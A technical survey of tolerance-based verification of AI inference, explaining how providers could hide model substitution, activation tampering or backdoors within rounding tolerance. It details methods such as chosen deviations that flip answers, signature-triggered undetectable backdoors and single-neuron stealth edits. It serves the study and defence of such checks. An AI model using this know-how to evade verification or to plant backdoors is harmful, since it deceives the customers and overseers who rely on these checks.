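# Hiding model changes within the numerical tolerance of approximate verification

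## What a tolerance check compares and why it accepts small differences

Approximate verification checks an AI computation by repeating it and accepting the original result if the two agree closely enough. It is needed because many people run AI models on machines that belong to someone else. A customer who pays a provider to run a model receives text but cannot see which model wrote it. Someone with a copy of the model can run the same request again and compare the results. The check has to accept small differences because two honest runs of the same model on the same request often disagree in the last digits. A dishonest provider may try to hide a change to the model within that tolerance.

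*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model's owner first publishes two cryptographic hashes, one of the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training) and one of the list of operations that the model performs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Publishing the hashes commits the owner to that model, because swapped weights would no longer match the published value. When a customer sends a question, the provider runs the model on its own graphics chips (GPUs), returns the answer and posts another hash that ties the answer to the question, the committed model, the type of chip and the software versions. For a fixed period, anyone may act as verifier and repeat the run, which is called replay. A verifier whose numbers differ from the provider's by more than a published threshold can open a dispute, and the two sides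 then narrow their disagreement down to a single operation small enough to judge. If nobody objects, the provider gets paid.

The tolerance band contains all differences below the threshold. To set it, Yao and colleagues ran each model on several types of GPU, recorded how much the results differed at every operation, and multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. They then tested the system on 1,000 honest runs per model, and none triggered a dispute.

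Replay takes less computing time than the original run. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but a verifier who already has the finished text can feed all of it in at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times. Processing the text all at once also changes the order of the arithmetic, so a replay can differ from the original run even on the same chip.

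### Why two correct runs differ

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. In the 32-bit format FP32, neighbouring values are about one part in ten million apart. The 16-bit format BF16 takes half the memory and is common in commercial serving, but its neighbouring values are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent apart. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total, and (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

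*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a matrix multiplication adds up the squares of all the entries in a 100 by 100 table, where each entry is 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 returns 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returns 0.99999905. Both chips are working correctly, but each selects a matrix-multiplication program (a kernel) that suits its design, and the two kernels group the partial sums differently.

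The hardware fixes part of the grouping. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, notes that the A100's BF16 circuits add eight products to the running total at a time, and software can't change that. Software does decide how to divide the matrix, and a new version may divide it differently. When Cankaya moved one model from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to version 12.1, its activations (the intermediate results inside the network) shifted by 1 to 5 percent in relative L2 distance, which is the length of the difference between two lists of numbers divided by the length of the original list. A later update, from 12.8 to 12.9, changed nothing on the same type of chip.

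Batch size also affects the output. Providers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes the shape of the matrices and therefore the choice of kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch size the largest source of differing outputs. Cankaya ranks number format first, then the software for the attention step, then the chip, with batch size near the bottom. The rankings are compatible because Cankaya compares the size of the numerical shifts, whereas a customer who sends the same prompt twice to the same service will usually get the same chip and software but a different batch size. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests in the batch made a difference, but their content did not.

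Honest runs differ mostly because of conditions that the verifier does not know. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects, for language models, the popular explanation that results vary because thousands of threads finish in an unpredictable order and their outputs are added in that order. Cankaya's measurements mostly support the paper. With chip type, software, number format, the split across GPUs and batch size all held fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exceptions were a few kernels for heavily compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order the threads arrive. A verifier who learns all of the conditions can attempt exact recomputation instead of allowing a tolerance.

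In *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, Yashwanth (2025) measured floating-point noise by multiplying the same input by the same matrix twice, once alone and once in a batch of 16, and repeating this 10,000 times. In BF16, the typical difference per output was 1.17 × 10⁻³. Yashwanth then treated the outputs as logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, and checked how often the top-scoring token changed. This happens only when the noise closes the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits. The top token never changed, although a model of independent random noise predicted that it would 1.36 percent of the time. The errors tended to shift the logits together, which preserves their order.

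That result covers one multiplication of random matrices. A language model chains many multiplications and then writes hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, even though the model always took its top-scoring token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. A verifier who compared only the finished texts would often accuse honest providers.

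### Weights, activations, logits and tokens

A verifier can compare four things, and the choice decides what kind of cheating remains possible.

Checking the weights requires no tolerance, because the verifier hashes the file and the hash either matches or does not. But a matching hash shows only that the right file exists, and the provider still controls everything that happens to it afterwards. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held the weights (and therefore their hash), chip and decoding settings constant and changed only the serving software. One model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 78.5 to 61.9 percent. The researchers trace such gaps partly to numerical drift and partly to different default settings for processing the logits.

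Of the values a check can compare, activations are closest to the computation that costs the provider money. In *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations of the last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes them and compares each stored number in two parts, the exponent (its rough size) and the mantissa (its digits). For BF16, the check fails if more than 38 exponents disagree, or if the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median. Large activations suit this check because rounding disturbs them least. Activations provide information even when the final token is unchanged, but they don't show how the provider picked the token. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit correct activations. *Which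 Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) stresses that the method also needs the provider to take part, and argues for audits that use only the returned text.

A check can also compare logits, which the network computes after its activations. Karvonen and colleagues describe a scheme called LOGIC that compares the 20 highest log-probabilities (logits rescaled into the logarithms of probabilities) at sampled positions in the text. A change anywhere in the network is visible to this kind of check only if it alters the logits. As with activations, correct logits for a text do not prove that the provider sampled the text from them.

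Tokens are what the customer actually receives. Models usually pick them partly at random, so a verifier has to recreate the random numbers as well. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a shared seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. The software adds a random amount g to each token's logit ℓ, scaled by the temperature T, a setting for how adventurous the choice should be, and takes the token with the highest total. If the verifier's own winner is v and the provider claims token c, the score for that position is

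(ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

The score is zero when the claimed token matches the verifier's, as it does for more than 98 percent of tokens, and grows as the claimed token becomes harder to explain by rounding. This checks the sampling step, which comparing activations or logits does not. However, the score has low resolution because a slightly degraded model often still produces over 95 percent of the right tokens. Those tokens provide no evidence of the degradation, so the verifier has to accumulate evidence over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

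All of this assumes that the verifier has the weights. An ordinary customer may have much less access. In the setting of *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the customer sees text and standard metadata, can use up to a few hundred output tokens per audit, and must compare the service with one it trusts. The provider controls the whole system and can send each request to any model it chooses.

### False alarms and missed cheating

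Karvonen and colleagues treat the decision as a statistical test. The verifier computes a score S for a batch of tokens and flags the batch if S exceeds a threshold τ, set beforehand using honest runs on trusted hardware. Raising τ lowers the false positive rate, the share of honest runs wrongly flagged, but lets more cheating through. They report results at a false positive rate of 1 percent. That is strict enough for an experiment, but a verifier checking a million honest batches at that rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) designs for an honest failure rate of at most about one in a million responses.

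The tolerance band also widens with each kind of hardware that the verifier accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B from A100 and H200 chips, they could no longer distinguish two small deviations from the noise: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a bug that, for 1 percent of tokens, chose at random between the top two. When verifier and provider used the same chip and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both. Honest runs with a different software package, from Hugging Face, differed about as much as runs that stored part of the model's working memory in 8 bits, a cost-cutting change that the method is supposed to catch. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the main honest pool. This was a judgement about what customers should accept, which measurement could not settle.

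More careful calibration helps only up to a point. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, studied kernels that multiply 8-bit integers. The multiplication is exact, so correct kernels can differ only when they scale the result and round it to BF16. Chen planted five plausible mistakes in that last stage and ran them on data from 196 layers of a small language model. The checks raised no false alarms, but four of the five mistakes passed every check every time. Each mistake changed an output by at most one BF16 step, which is also the smallest tolerance that accepts the differences between correct kernels, so no threshold can separate the two.

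Song reaches the same lower limit on tolerance by considering a provider who wants to save money. Chips store attention weights, which set how much each earlier token counts, with limited precision. A check that never rejects an honest run must accept rounding errors at that precision, so it also accepts runs in which the provider skips tokens whose weights are smaller than those errors. Each of these differences may be harmless on its own, but experiments are needed to show whether a determined provider could combine them to change the answer.

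### What a hash of the weights fixes

The provider could hide four kinds of change within the tolerance band. It could serve a substitute model, usually a cheaper one, such as a copy quantized to use fewer bits per number. It could edit a few of the real model's weights. It could run the right weights but alter the activations. Or it could run the model correctly almost all the time and change only rare outputs.

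A published hash reveals any later edit to the committed weights, because changing even a single bit gives a different hash. If the edit was made before publication, the owner commits to the tampered model, and every later check against the hash will succeed. Möller and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers at this earlier stage, and who may be the model's supplier or may have uploaded a doctored copy to a public site.

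A hash of the committed weights doesn't detect a substitute model, because the provider can leave the committed file unchanged while serving customers with a cheaper model. Only a replay with the committed weights can reveal the substitution, and only if the difference exceeds the tolerance band. Altering activations also leaves the weights unchanged, so Yao and colleagues assume a dishonest provider who cannot change the weights or the list of operations but may add small amounts to any intermediate result.

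With rare outputs, the verifier also faces a sampling problem. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier replays k of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 replays give a 96 percent chance of drawing a false one. That is the chance of detection only if replaying a false record always exposes it, which is uncertain when the record falls within the tolerance band.

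A commitment can cover more than weights. Song's commitment also fixes the number formats, the hidden instructions the provider adds to each request, the token sampling rule, and the rounding permitted in each operation. Song lists seven ways providers might save money, including smaller models, lower precision, skipped layers, and a shortened context. The wider commitment, together with a fresh random number in each request, directly rules out two of the seven, namely changed hidden instructions and recycled answers to earlier requests. For the other five, Song has to measure how much bad computation each one produces.

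### Who relies on these checks

Cloud customers want the model they pay for, at the advertised precision. In open computing markets, where strangers rent out their GPUs, the check also determines who gets paid. TOPLOC comes from Prime Intellect, which builds such a network. Other projects avoid tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes by comparing repeated runs bit for bit, and *Verde* (2025) uses a referee to judge between rival computers running operations written to preserve order.

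States may come to depend on replay too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how governments could confirm that a rival's declared training runs and deployments took place as described. One option is to re-run parts of the declared work on trusted machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using a data centre that both sides trust, but warns that it would need access to code that governments may guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Cankaya's worry, which has little to do with saving money, is that a state that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it could use unexplained rounding differences to smuggle out data or hide extra computation.

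### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on what fits inside a tolerance band varies in kind and strength. A mathematical proof can cover every possible attack, but only under its assumptions about rounding, and worst-case bounds can be far looser than reality. Yao and colleagues measured differences between chips that were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits for transformers, the design behind today's language models. In a controlled experiment the researcher knows what changed, so a change that passes a particular check proves that the check has a gap. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better one may exist. Observations of commercial services show what providers do in practice, but outsiders seldom know what actually ran, and an honest fault can look just like deliberate cost-cutting. Comparisons of loose, tight and exact checks on the same changes are the most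 direct evidence of how much a smaller tolerance prevents, but they cover only the models, chips and changes that researchers have tested.

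## What rounding-error mathematics allows inside the band

Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of long sums. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, with a rounding error at each addition. Two standard formulas from numerical analysis bound the total error in such a sum, and a verifier can use either one as a threshold. Both formulas describe errors on honest hardware, but a provider who chooses the errors can do far more within the same threshold than accidental rounding does.

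### Two bounds on the error in a sum

Both formulas assume that for each operation the computer returns the exact answer multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is a rounding error no larger than u, the unit roundoff of the number format. For FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Suppose that a computer adds n numbers, x₁ to x_n, from left to right. Each addition multiplies the running total by a new factor (1 + δ), so by the end each number has picked up one factor for every addition it went through. The first two numbers go through all n − 1 additions, and the last goes through one. A product of n − 1 such factors can differ from 1 by at most

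γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

The error in the total is therefore at most γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_n|). As long as (n − 1)u is small, the denominator of γ stays close to 1 and the bound grows in proportion to n. The bound holds for any order of addition, because no number can go through more than n − 1 additions, so it covers chips and kernels the verifier has never seen.

This worst case requires every rounding error to be as large as possible and have the same sign. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, derive a smaller bound by assuming that the errors are independent and average zero. The logarithm of the product is then a sum of small random terms, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sum is likely to stray from its average. Positive and negative errors mostly cancel, so the drift grows with √n instead of n. The product differs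 from 1 by at most about λ√n·u, with a probability of about 1 − 2e^(−λ²/2). The verifier chooses λ to set its confidence level, with λ = 3 giving 97.8 percent and λ = 4 giving 99.93 percent.

For a sum of 4,096 terms in FP32, the worst-case bound is 4,095 × 6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ of the summed magnitudes. The probabilistic bound with λ = 4 is 4 × 64 × 6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is one-sixteenth of the worst-case bound.

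These figures are fractions of the summed magnitudes, not of the answer. If the magnitudes add up to 1,000 but positive and negative terms cancel to leave a total of 1, the worst-case bound allows an error of 0.24, or 24 percent of the answer, and the probabilistic bound allows 1.5 percent.

Both formulas break down in low precision. In *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, Hallman (2021) gives the unit roundoff of BF16 as about 4 × 10⁻³ and notes that classical bounds can be entirely uninformative at that precision. With 4,096 terms in BF16, (n − 1)u is about 16, and the worst-case formula is valid only when this value is below 1. The probabilistic formula still gives a bound, but the bound is larger than the sum of the terms' magnitudes. Chips usually avoid the problem by keeping the running total of a BF16 multiplication in 32 bits and rounding at the end.

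The 99.93 percent applies to one product of rounding factors, and a sum of n terms contains about n such products. Higham and Mary's theorem for a whole inner product (a sum of products, as in matrix multiplication) therefore subtracts the chance of failure once per term. With 4,096 terms and λ = 4, the total subtracted exceeds 100 percent, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Raising λ to about 5.7 restores the 99.93 percent and narrows the gap between the two bounds from 16-fold to 11-fold. Yao and colleagues keep λ = 4 and apply the 99.93 percent to the whole sum. This is correct to a first approximation, because the error in the total is roughly the sum of each δ times the running total at that point, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to that sum.

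Rounding error on real hardware is usually much smaller than either bound. Hallman notes that the square-root bound is still too large by a factor of around √n when the summed numbers are random with an average of zero, because the running total then stays small. For 4,096 terms that is another factor of 64, which puts typical honest noise about 1,000 times below the worst case, at the upper end of the gaps that Yao and colleagues measured on transformers. Yao and colleagues use the probabilistic bound only at the end of a dispute, when a single operation remains, as a test that takes little compute. If that test is inconclusive, a committee applies tighter, measured thresholds. They do not carry the bounds from one operation to the next, because the result would be too loose to use in a deep network.

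Higham and Mary acknowledge that real rounding errors are not always independent. For example, a repeated pair of operands produces the same error each time. Assuming independence is a reasonable approximation for honest hardware, but the assumption does not cover a provider who chooses the errors.

### Chosen and random deviations

A layer's d activations form a list of numbers, which mathematicians treat as an arrow in d-dimensional space. A provider who alters them adds a second arrow, Δ, whose length ε has to stay within the tolerance band. The effect on the answer depends on the logit margin m between the top token and a rival. The gradient g is the list of rates at which m changes as each activation changes. To first order, meaning for changes small enough that those rates stay constant, the margin moves by

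g · Δ = |g| × ε × cos θ,

where |g| is the length of the gradient and θ is the angle between the two arrows.

If the provider points Δ directly against the gradient, the margin falls by |g|ε. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random Δ is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The squared cosines of the angles between a vector and the d axes sum to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. With d = 4,096, a random deviation moves the margin by about 1/64 as much as one of the same length pointed against the gradient.

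Shrinking the band tenfold divides ε by ten, so the chosen and random deviations each move the margin a tenth as far. The ratio between the two shifts is still 64, since it depends only on the number of dimensions. Yao and colleagues saw roughly proportional scaling on the language model Qwen3-8B. When they let an attacker use one, two and three times the measured noise limits, the margin against the closest group of rival tokens moved by 0.77, 1.45 and 2.05 on average.

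Some checks, including the bounds above, limit each activation's deviation separately instead of the total length of the deviation. The most harmful deviation then pushes every activation to its limit in whichever direction lowers the margin. Its advantage over random signs is at most √d, which it reaches when all entries of the gradient have the same size. The advantage is about 0.8√d, or 51 for 4,096 dimensions, if the entries follow a bell curve, and smaller if a few activations dominate the gradient.

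A provider who could choose only the order of the additions could produce larger rounding errors than repeated ordinary runs would. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) built a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 products and compares the total with a cutoff. They placed an input exactly on the cutoff, where the true total is zero. Repeating the same run 1,000 times gave totals within about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ of zero, while trying every distinct order gave totals up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ away. When they moved the input off the cutoff in small steps, the answer stopped flipping between repeated runs after 700 steps, but some orders could still change it until 2,400 steps. A calibration that relies on repeated honest runs can therefore underestimate the rounding error a correct kernel could produce.

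### When an answer flips

The answer changes when the deviation lowers the margin by more than its starting value, m. If the provider can choose the deviation's direction, this requires |g|ε > m, where g is the margin's gradient and ε is the deviation's length, so the deviation must be longer than m/|g|.

In an illustrative case, a layer's activations have length 100, the answer's margin is 0.5 and the margin's gradient has length 2. A deviation of length 0.25, a relative L2 distance of 0.25 percent, can then flip the answer. If the verifier accepts 1 percent, the provider can use a deviation of length 1 and move the margin by 2, four times what it needs. A random deviation of that length would typically move the margin by only 0.03 and would not change the answer. If the verifier tightens the band to 0.1 percent, the provider can move the margin by only 0.2, so this answer is safe, but answers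 with margins below 0.2 can still be flipped.

The verifier cannot tighten the band below honest noise. Suppose that honest noise fills the band and points in random directions. Honest runs then typically move the margin 1/64 as much as a dishonest provider could. An answer whose margin is 20 times the typical honest shift will almost never flip in honest runs, but a provider who stays inside the band can flip it. Agreement between honest runs, such as the unchanged top tokens in Yashwanth's 10,000 multiplications, is therefore weak evidence that an answer is safe from a deviation the provider chooses. If honest errors move all the logits together, as Yashwanth also found, they change the margin even less, and the provider's advantage could exceed a factor of 64.

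The number format determines how much room the tolerance band leaves for hidden changes. In the experiments in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), rounding noise from honest FP32 runs stayed orders of magnitude below the smallest deviation that changed an answer, but noise from honest BF16 runs did not. The smallest such deviations were mostly in the later layers. The paper recommends FP32 as the minimum precision for checking inference.

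Yao and colleagues suggest a further safeguard for near-ties, where two tokens' logits are so close that tolerated noise alone could decide between them. The parties agree in advance on a rule for choosing between such tokens, such as a fixed order or a choice that depends on a hash of public data. Honest machines then choose the same token. The rule also stops a provider from picking the winner of a near-tie, but a provider who can close a larger gap between logits may still be able to create a near-tie.

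### Deviations at many layers

If a provider can move the margin by the same amount at each of 36 layers, altering all of them at once moves it 36 times as far, to first order. Random deviations at 36 layers partly cancel, so together they move the margin only about 6 times as far as one layer's deviation. The provider's advantage over chance then grows from 64 to 64 × 6, or 384.

How much of this the provider can use depends on the check. If the verifier recomputes each layer from the provider's claimed input, the provider gets a fresh allowance at each layer, because the check at layer 10 does not count deviations from the first nine. Comparing every layer with the verifier's own complete run is stricter, because earlier deviations carry forward and count against the threshold at each later layer. Honest noise does not seem to accumulate this way. On three trained models, Yao and colleagues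 found that honest differences between chips stayed roughly flat from the first operation to the last, typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

The first-order sum assumes that the deviations do not change the gradients, which becomes less accurate as the deviations grow. A network can also amplify a small change so strongly that a deviation within the tolerance at a single layer is enough to change the output. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves an extreme case of this.

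Zamir considers simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), except the last layer, which only multiplies. The weights and outputs have known maximum sizes. The provider hands over the values at every layer, and the verifier recomputes each layer from the provider's values for the previous one, accepting if no number is off by more than a fixed tolerance. Under these assumptions, anyone can convert any such network into another that gives exactly the same output on every input when the arithmetic is exact. But for any input to the converted network, the provider can hand over values that pass the check at every layer and end in any output within the permitted range.

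The converted network has a few extra units per layer that stay at zero in an exact run, and its later layers amplify any nonzero value in them. The weights need not look unusual. Zamir's example has 20 layers, a tolerance of 0.001 and outputs that range up to 20. Doubling a deviation at each of 18 layers multiplies it by about 262,000, so the last layer needs a weight of only 0.15 to reach any output in the range.

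The theorem shows that passing every local check does not guarantee a nearly correct answer, but it concerns a network built for the purpose, so it does not show that ordinary trained models behave this way. It also does not cover the attention and normalisation steps in language models. When Yao and colleagues attacked ordinary trained models within their measured thresholds, they never changed an answer.

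Zamir replies that a verifier should not assume the network was built in good faith. The party that commits to the weights may also have built the model, and benchmark tests cannot distinguish the two versions because their outputs are identical. The theorem therefore matters most when the provider supplies its own model, and much less when it must run a public model from a trusted source.

This construction also depends on giving every unit the same fixed tolerance. The rounding bounds above scale with the summed magnitudes, and a sum of zeros has no rounding error, so a verifier who applied these bounds to each unit would accept no deviation in the extra units. A less tidy construction might hide its amplifying units among active ones, but Zamir's note does not explore this.

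### Why proofs reject only answers far from the truth

A verifier can check a computation without replaying it by using an interactive proof, in which the provider answers random challenges that are hard to pass if its result is wrong. Cryptographers require such a proof to be complete (honest answers pass) and sound (wrong answers almost always fail). In exact arithmetic every answer is either right or wrong, so these two requirements cover every case, but approximate arithmetic leaves a gap between them.

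The gap is present even in a simple check. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng et al., 2026) describes systems in which a trusted processor checks an untrusted GPU's matrix multiplications with Freivalds' algorithm. To check that C = A × B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices again. In exact arithmetic, any mismatch proves that C is wrong. In floating point, the two sides differ slightly even when C is right, so the verifier has to ignore small mismatches. A wrong C with errors of that size will pass, and one with somewhat larger errors can also pass if the random numbers make them cancel. The verifier can reliably reject C only when its errors are large enough to make such cancellation unlikely.

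Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, built the approximate proof system that prompted Zamir's note. In the classical sum-check protocol, the provider proves the value of a huge sum in rounds, and each round replaces the claim with a simpler one at a random point. Bitan and colleagues let the verifier accept a small mismatch δ in each round. Their guarantee depends on the ratio of δ to the error Δ in the provider's original claim, so a claim off by much more than δ almost certainly fails, while the proof gives little protection against a claim off by only slightly more. They found that a cheating provider can make its error appear a little smaller in every round until it falls within δ.

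Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extend the method to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. They define the gap explicitly with two distances, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest provider whose answer is within Δ₀ of the exact result, and with high probability rejects any answer farther away than Δ. There is no guarantee for answers in between.

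The gap arises because the usual soundness argument relies on counting zeros. In exact arithmetic, a false claim produces a nonzero polynomial, which has no more zeros than its degree, so a random challenge rarely hits one. But a verifier who tolerates rounding accepts any value close to zero, and a nonzero polynomial can stay close to zero at every point the verifier might choose. Das and colleagues give the example Δ₀·X, which never exceeds Δ₀ in size at any of their verifier's possible points. They prove instead that a polynomial that is large somewhere is unlikely to be small at a random point, which helps only if the provider's error starts out large enough.

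The gap widens with depth. Das and colleagues work backward from the input layer, where the verifier can do the final check itself, and calculate how large an error must be at each earlier step to still be detectable at the next. This size is multiplied at each step. If it doubled at each of 36 layers, Δ would be 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, times Δ₀. They find that the number of extra digits of precision needed to compensate grows roughly in proportion to depth. These are upper limits from a proof, so a provider may not be able to exploit the whole gap, but the proof does not rule it out.

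Bitan and colleagues add that if a provider can choose the direction of every error, the verifier also needs a limit on how far those errors can move the final answer. They consider this easy for well-behaved computations but inherently difficult for neural networks, and cite Zamir's result.

Sampling creates a similar gap even without rounding. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all of its activations. The verifier then follows one random path from the output back to the input and recomputes each activation on it from the values that feed into it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but a verifier who reads so little of the computation can easily miss a few wrong values. Anchuri and colleagues relate their method to proofs of proximity, which establish only that something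 is close to correct. Their formal guarantee, "other-model soundness", covers a provider who uses a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one, but not one who uses a lightly quantized copy that gives nearly the same answers.

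## Proofs that testing outputs cannot rule out a hidden change

A hidden change can pass even a check that allows no rounding error, as long as it affects only inputs that the verifier never tries. For example, a backdoored model behaves normally until an input meets a secret condition, the trigger, and then gives an answer that the attacker chose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing may never find such a change, however many inputs the tester tries.

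Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back, and the model does well. But the firm can use a secret key to adjust a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

### Why no test input reveals the backdoor

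The proof uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the private key, producing a valid signature is infeasible. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key. If h is the original model, the altered model returns

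the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature; h(x), otherwise.

The two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which they differ would therefore have forged a signature, so if no efficient program can forge one, no efficient program can find a difference. This remains true even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers and reads the altered model's weights. The result holds for any original model and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

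Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler version, in which the trigger is a pattern of n bits computed from the input. An ordinary input matches the pattern by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and they suggest an n of about 2,000, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. But anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can work out the pattern. If the trigger is a valid signature instead, a verifier who captures some triggered inputs still cannot construct a new one.

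The proof shows that the inputs that trigger the backdoor are hidden, but not that the backdoor itself is. The network has to contain a part that checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who examines the model may recognise it. They also show that this part can fit into a network four layers deep, so a deep model would not need extra layers.

### Testers who can read the weights

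A stronger theorem shows that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when given every weight and all of the training data. It covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer. One applies a cosine function to random combinations of the inputs (random Fourier features), and the other applies ReLU to random combinations.

In both cases the firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The replacements look random to any tester who cannot solve certain problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A verifier who checks training by replaying it with the firm's random numbers will therefore reproduce the backdoored model bit for bit. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, demand a proof that the firm sampled them properly, or have several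 servers generate them jointly.

The white-box backdoor (one hidden from testers who can see the weights) is weaker in other ways. The firm activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so a single before-and-after pair reveals the pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger misleading inputs than the firm's, so the change is undetectable but gives the firm no special power.

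Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box result to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. For these networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling the two models apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 100, that is roughly 0.1. The attacker gains less than in the loan example, because the key yields pairs of very different inputs that give nearly the same output but doesn't let the attacker choose that output.

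The guarantees are weaker for networks in practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. A pretrained model has only one set of weights, so there is no natural range of clean models to compare it with. The paper therefore proves that an efficient tester cannot distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. A verifier who has the original file can see at once that the weights have changed. The backdoored models also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which an ordinary test might reveal.

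*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern networks, but it says the 2022 proofs do not carry over because the weights of a trained network follow an unknown distribution. It only conjectures that its backdoors are undetectable. One proof does cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it depends on a form of program scrambling too slow for practical use and requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs.

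### Edits that change the answer to one prompt

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies a much simpler change. An attacker with write access to the weights of an ordinary language model alters one neuron so that the model gives a chosen response to a chosen prompt. The edit requires no retraining or knowledge of the training data, and can often be made on a laptop. The edited neuron should respond only when a prompt's activations at that layer point in almost the same direction as those of the chosen prompt. The theory gives an upper limit on how often other prompts will trigger it by accident.

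Suppose all activations are scaled to length 1, and the neuron responds when the cosine of the angle between a prompt's activation and the chosen prompt's activation is above 1 − θ. Sutton and colleagues used θ = 0.005, an angle of about 6 degrees. Let p be the chance that a random prompt falls within that angle. Two independent random prompts both fall within it with probability p², in which case they are within about 12 degrees of each other. So p² is at most P, the chance that two random prompts are that close, and p is at most √P.

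The property that governs the edit is therefore how thinly the model spreads different prompts across its activation space. Sutton and colleagues express it as an intrinsic dimension,

n = −1 − log₂ P,

which makes the bound on accidental activation 2^(−(1 + n)/2). They chose the scale so that points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball have n = d when the closeness threshold is zero. An intrinsic dimension of 20 limits accidental activation to about 1 prompt in 1,400, and a dimension of 40 to about 1 in 1.5 million.

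A verifier can measure this without knowing whether anyone has edited the model. Sutton and colleagues estimated it from 20,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia and found that it was usually far below the number of activations in a layer. It was highest about halfway through the model, where edits also worked best. The 20,000 prompts form about 200 million pairs, so the smallest observable nonzero share of close pairs is 1 in 200 million. The square root of that share is about 1 in 14,000, so the sample cannot establish any rarer rate of activation.

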